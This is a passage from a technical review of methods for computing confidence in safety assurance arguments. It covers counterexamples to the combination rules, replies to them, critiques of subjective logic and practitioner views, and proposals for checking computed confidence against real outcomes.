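Most of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples can be traced either to an assessor's inputs or to how the technique combined them, although Graydon and Holloway do not group the counterexamples this way.

| Case | Implausible result | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Airport X-ray machine | Belief of 0.90 that all causes of overradiation are gone, despite a failed software test | Rule: "or" where every cause matters |
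| Airspeed sensor | A critical part fails too often, yet confidence drops only from high to medium | Rule: weighted average |
| Engine software | Very high confidence, although one of four safety requirements has almost no support | Rule: support for three requirements outweighs the fourth |
| Hazard log | Very high confidence in a log by two incompetent engineers | Input: the question is whether competency records exist, not what they contain |
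| Two systems with very different risks | Identical safety ratings, although one risk is about a million times the other | Rule: frequency and severity of failures enter separately |

The X-ray machine example shows why the sorting matters. A proof supports the claim that the software is correct, with the opinion (0.95, 0, 0.05), and a failed test contradicts it, with (0, 0.95, 0.05). Fusing the two gives about (0.49, 0.49, 0.03), which is a fair summary of the conflict. Graydon and Holloway present the case as a failure of this fusion rule, but belief rises to 0.90 only in the next step, when Duan and colleagues, who proposed the technique, use "or" to combine the software claim with a claim about a timer interlock that has a belief of 0.81. With "and", belief would be 0.49 × 0.81, or about 0.40.

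One of the counterexamples seems less damaging than Graydon and Holloway suggest. Under Cyra and Górski's rule for necessary premises, assessors can have high confidence or better that engineers have dealt with each of twenty hazards, yet have very low confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway call this implausible, but unless the doubts share causes, twenty claims that each have a probability of 0.95 have a probability of only 0.36 of all being true. Herd and colleagues' multiplication would have the same effect, though unlike averaging, it would also prevent overall confidence from staying high when the claim about one hazard is refuted.

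Graydon and Holloway conclude that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for fielding a critical system, though they do not claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong. They also found no trustworthy source for the numbers that assessors must supply. Few of the papers include guidance on what to do with the result, so a reader who learns that confidence is 80 percent cannot tell whether that is ample or far too little.

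### Checking the logic before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025 that their own method avoids these counterexamples, because reviewers calculate only after they have judged the argument sound. Nobody could judge the claim about hazard 20 to be true, so the argument would fail before anyone took an average. The distrusted hazard list would fail in the same way. If someone calculated anyway, multiplying 0.9 by 0.001 would give a confidence of 0.09 percent instead of 86 percent.

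Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend two of their own rules for general use. One multiplies the confidence in all the subclaims, and the other adds up the doubts. They withdrew both because the results get lower at every level of the argument and hardly reflect its structure. They illustrate this with the AI safety case by Barrett and colleagues, in which an operator must detect a novel cyberattack, revise the safety case and take the system offline. Confidence in the three steps is 48, 81 and 56 percent. Adding the doubts gives zero confidence in the whole, and multiplying gives 21.8 percent. They still consider the product correct for this case, because each step presupposes the one before. They also suggest using both rules to flag weak subclaims.

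The new method has a different rule for each way that subclaims can relate to one another. For three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, their rules give:

| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |
| One covers everything the others cover | Largest confidence | 0.900 |
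| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50, 30 and 20 percent) | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| Each depends on the ones before | Product of conditional confidences (0.90, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.761 |
| Unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.550 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3 to 45 percent. Choosing the row is therefore a judgement that can matter more than any of the three confidences, and it needs the same record and scrutiny. Suppose testing gives 95 percent confidence that there is no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90 percent. The combined doubt is 0.5 percent if their doubts are independent, but 5 percent if static analysis misses everything that testing misses.

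The weighted average also brings back some of the problem with the 21 hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, one hazard alone accounts for 60 percent of the risk, another alone for 30 percent, and all other cases for 10 percent. Confidence in the corresponding subclaims is 90, 95 and 80 percent, which gives a weighted average of 90.5 percent. By the law of total probability, this is the chance that the system copes with the next hazard to arise. The probability that the engineers have dealt with every hazard is at most 80 percent, and is 68 percent if the subclaims are independent. A soundness review would not expose the difference, since the reviewers have judged every subclaim to be true. It therefore matters whether the parent claim is about the next hazard or about all of them.

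The reply does not cover errors in the elicited conditional probabilities. Assessors still estimate the probability of each claim given its evidence, and the reviewers' soundness check catches only errors that make a claim look false. Suppose the assessors give a probability of 0.95 that the hazard list is complete, when people who knew the system better would say 0.70. Confidence in safety would come out at 0.855 instead of 0.63, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

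Bloomfield and Rushby's example Bayesian network has the same weakness. It gives a 99.5 percent probability that software is correct once it has passed its tests. But their inputs imply that this probability is already 98.5 percent before testing, and that one incorrect program in three would pass. If the starting probability were 80 percent, passing the same tests would raise it to only 92 percent. They acknowledge that they chose these numbers arbitrarily, and they value such models more for what they reveal about relationships than for the figures. That is a reasonable defence of what-if exercises, but it offers little support for comparing a result with an acceptance threshold.

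### Are opinions and counts interchangeable?

Methods that use opinions face another objection, which concerns the link between opinions and Beta distributions. In 2014 Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, listed three formulas that Jøsang had used for it. For the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) they give different curves:

| Version | Formula for α | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.1 |
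|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 + b/u | Beta(4.5, 1.5), mean 0.75 | Beta(4.5, 1.5), mean 0.75 |
| 2003–2004 | 2a + 2b/u | Beta(8, 2), mean 0.80 | Beta(7.2, 2.8), mean 0.72 |
| 2013 draft, with W = 2 | 1 + W × b/u | Beta(8, 2), mean 0.80 | Beta(8, 2), mean 0.80 |

Dezert and colleagues conclude that at least one of the formulas must be wrong. An assessor can choose between them by checking which one matches the projected probability, b + a × u. This is 0.80 with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.72 with a base rate of 0.1, and only the 2003–2004 formula matches both values. That formula is safe to use, with W in place of 2.

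When Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the X-ray example with Jøsang's later formula, their numbers did not match because Duan and colleagues had used the 1997 version, which they had come across first. The opinion (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) corresponds to nine observations under the 1997 version and eighteen under the later one.

Dezert and colleagues also point out that belief and disbelief only set bounds on a probability, not the shape of the curve between those bounds. This hardly matters for an opinion calculated from counts, because the counts and the prior produce the Beta distribution, but it is a fair objection to opinions that come from words. An engineer who calls a new sensor "likely, with some confidence" to work may think it will work either nearly always or hardly ever. Software will replace that view with a curve with a single peak.

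Their objection to the fusion rule is that it mishandles agreement. If two sources both hold the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2), the rule gives:

b = (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)/(0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.89

The numerator omits the product of the two beliefs, 0.8 × 0.8. Dezert and colleagues consider this illogical because that product represents what the sources agree on. Dempster's rule includes it and gives a combined belief of 0.96.

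Jøsang had already defended the rule in 2001 by deriving it from the combination of two Beta distributions. With W = 2, each source has seen eight successes, and the combined sixteen give 16/18, or 0.89. Dezert and colleagues respond that the derivation or the link to Beta distributions is probably flawed too, because the fusion rule is so doubtful. This argument assumes what they need to show. The rule suits two samples of the same success rate, but their objection is stronger for independent evidence about a single fact, such as the team's history and the design review combined earlier.

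Their numerical example reduces an opinion about three possibilities, A, B and C, to a true-or-false opinion about A before fusion. The evidence gives A a belief of 0.10, a disbelief of 0.40 and an uncertainty of 0.50. Dividing each uncommitted share of belief equally among the possibilities it covers gives A a probability of 0.30, but with a base rate of 1/3, (0.10, 0.40, 0.50) projects to only 0.27. Jøsang's procedure restores the 0.30 by changing the opinion to (0.15, 0.40, 0.45). Dezert and colleagues call this ad hoc and propose (0.21, 0.51, 0.28), which they derive from entropy, a measure of information. Both opinions project to 0.30, but with W = 2, theirs is equivalent to about five observations and Jøsang's to about two and a half, although the evidence is the same. They concede that the practical value of their version remains to be shown. Assurance arguments usually avoid this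 problem because assessors judge a claim as true or false from the start.

### What practitioners do

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who write assurance cases and found a gap between the methods in the literature and what practitioners need. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, participants doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" or that quantitative methods give trustworthy results.

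The interviews also form part of Diemert's dissertation, which describes the method. Diemert recruited people from professional networks, asked everyone the same prepared questions by video call and followed up by email. Two analysts then independently labelled each line of the transcripts by topic. This method is well suited to finding out what kinds of objection exist, but not to measuring how common they are. Even if nobody in a random sample of 19 used a certain method, up to 15 percent of the profession might still use it. The requirements that Diemert draws from the practitioners' perspective include results that people can interpret, a calculation they can follow and a criterion for when to stop.

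Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the assurance company DNV, avoid numbers in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. They object that a probability does not show how much knowledge it is based on, and that this information is lost as the number moves up the argument. Their method classes every claim as true, false or uncertain. An assessor may call a claim true or false only if the evidence points consistently one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trusted and the method behind it is sound. An assessor may also treat a claim as an assumption if someone can enforce it or detect when it stops being true.

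One example compares a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs with experts who inspect the structure in person. The tool found about as many cracks in the test images as experts found in the same images. But nobody knows whether experts find more cracks on site than in photographs. However good the test results are, this makes the justification for relying on the image test uncertain, and therefore also the claim that the tool matches on-site inspection.

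Hafver and colleagues mention a numerical version but warn against using it, because it would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. If A is the supporting argument and B its justification, then:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × [1 − P(B)]

Even this formula fixes the negative conditional, the probability of the conclusion when the justification fails, at 0.5. For the distrusted hazard list, with P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.001, it gives 50 percent, while Zhao and colleagues' network gives 86 percent and Bloomfield and Rushby's product gives 0.09 percent. Nearly all of the difference comes from what each method assumes about a system whose hazard list is incomplete.

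The three-valued method makes that difference harmless by returning "uncertain". But like the qualitative method of Idmessaoud and colleagues, it does not account for the small doubts that accumulate in a long argument. Hafver and colleagues say they have not yet tested it on real cases.

### Comparing confidence with later failures

The most direct test would compare computed confidence with what later happened to the systems. None of the fifteen papers that Graydon and Holloway reviewed makes this comparison, and neither Bloomfield and Rushby nor Hafver and colleagues does so for their newer methods. Cooke's seed questions and Barrett and colleagues' forecasting test compare judgements with outcomes, but they test the people or models that supply the inputs, not the confidence calculated for a whole argument. There is therefore no direct evidence that a high computed figure predicts a safer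 system.

Graydon and Holloway propose compiling a historical record and checking whether systems with higher confidence had fewer accidents. They acknowledge that accidents are rare and that most safety arguments are confidential. The check would also require many systems. If two groups of systems had accurate confidence figures of 0.95 and 0.80, a researcher would need outcomes for about 75 systems in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For 0.999 and 0.99, the researcher would need roughly 1,000 in each. Systems with low confidence may also never enter service, so their outcomes would be missing from the record, just as they are for components with inadequate test suites.

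Confidence figures could correlate clearly with outcomes and still be inaccurate. If systems rated 0.95 met their safety targets 70 percent of the time and systems rated 0.80 did so 40 percent of the time, the ranking would be useful but both figures would be much too high.

Two of the tests that Graydon and Holloway suggest can be run without waiting for accidents. One is to give several assessors the same argument and see whether they give similar figures. The other is to have several teams write acceptable arguments for the same system and see whether the figures agree. Disagreement would show that a technique is unreliable, but passing both tests would not show that it is accurate, because a technique that always reported medium confidence would pass too.

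An organisation could also collect outcomes for the lower claims in its arguments, because these outcomes are available much sooner than accident data. For example, the obstacle detector's manufacturer could record its confidence that the test suite covers the operating conditions and then have a separate team audit the suite. A few full-sized arguments would supply hundreds of results, although claims about the same system tend to fail together. To test the combination rules as well as the inputs, the manufacturer would have to audit parent claims along with the premises beneath them.
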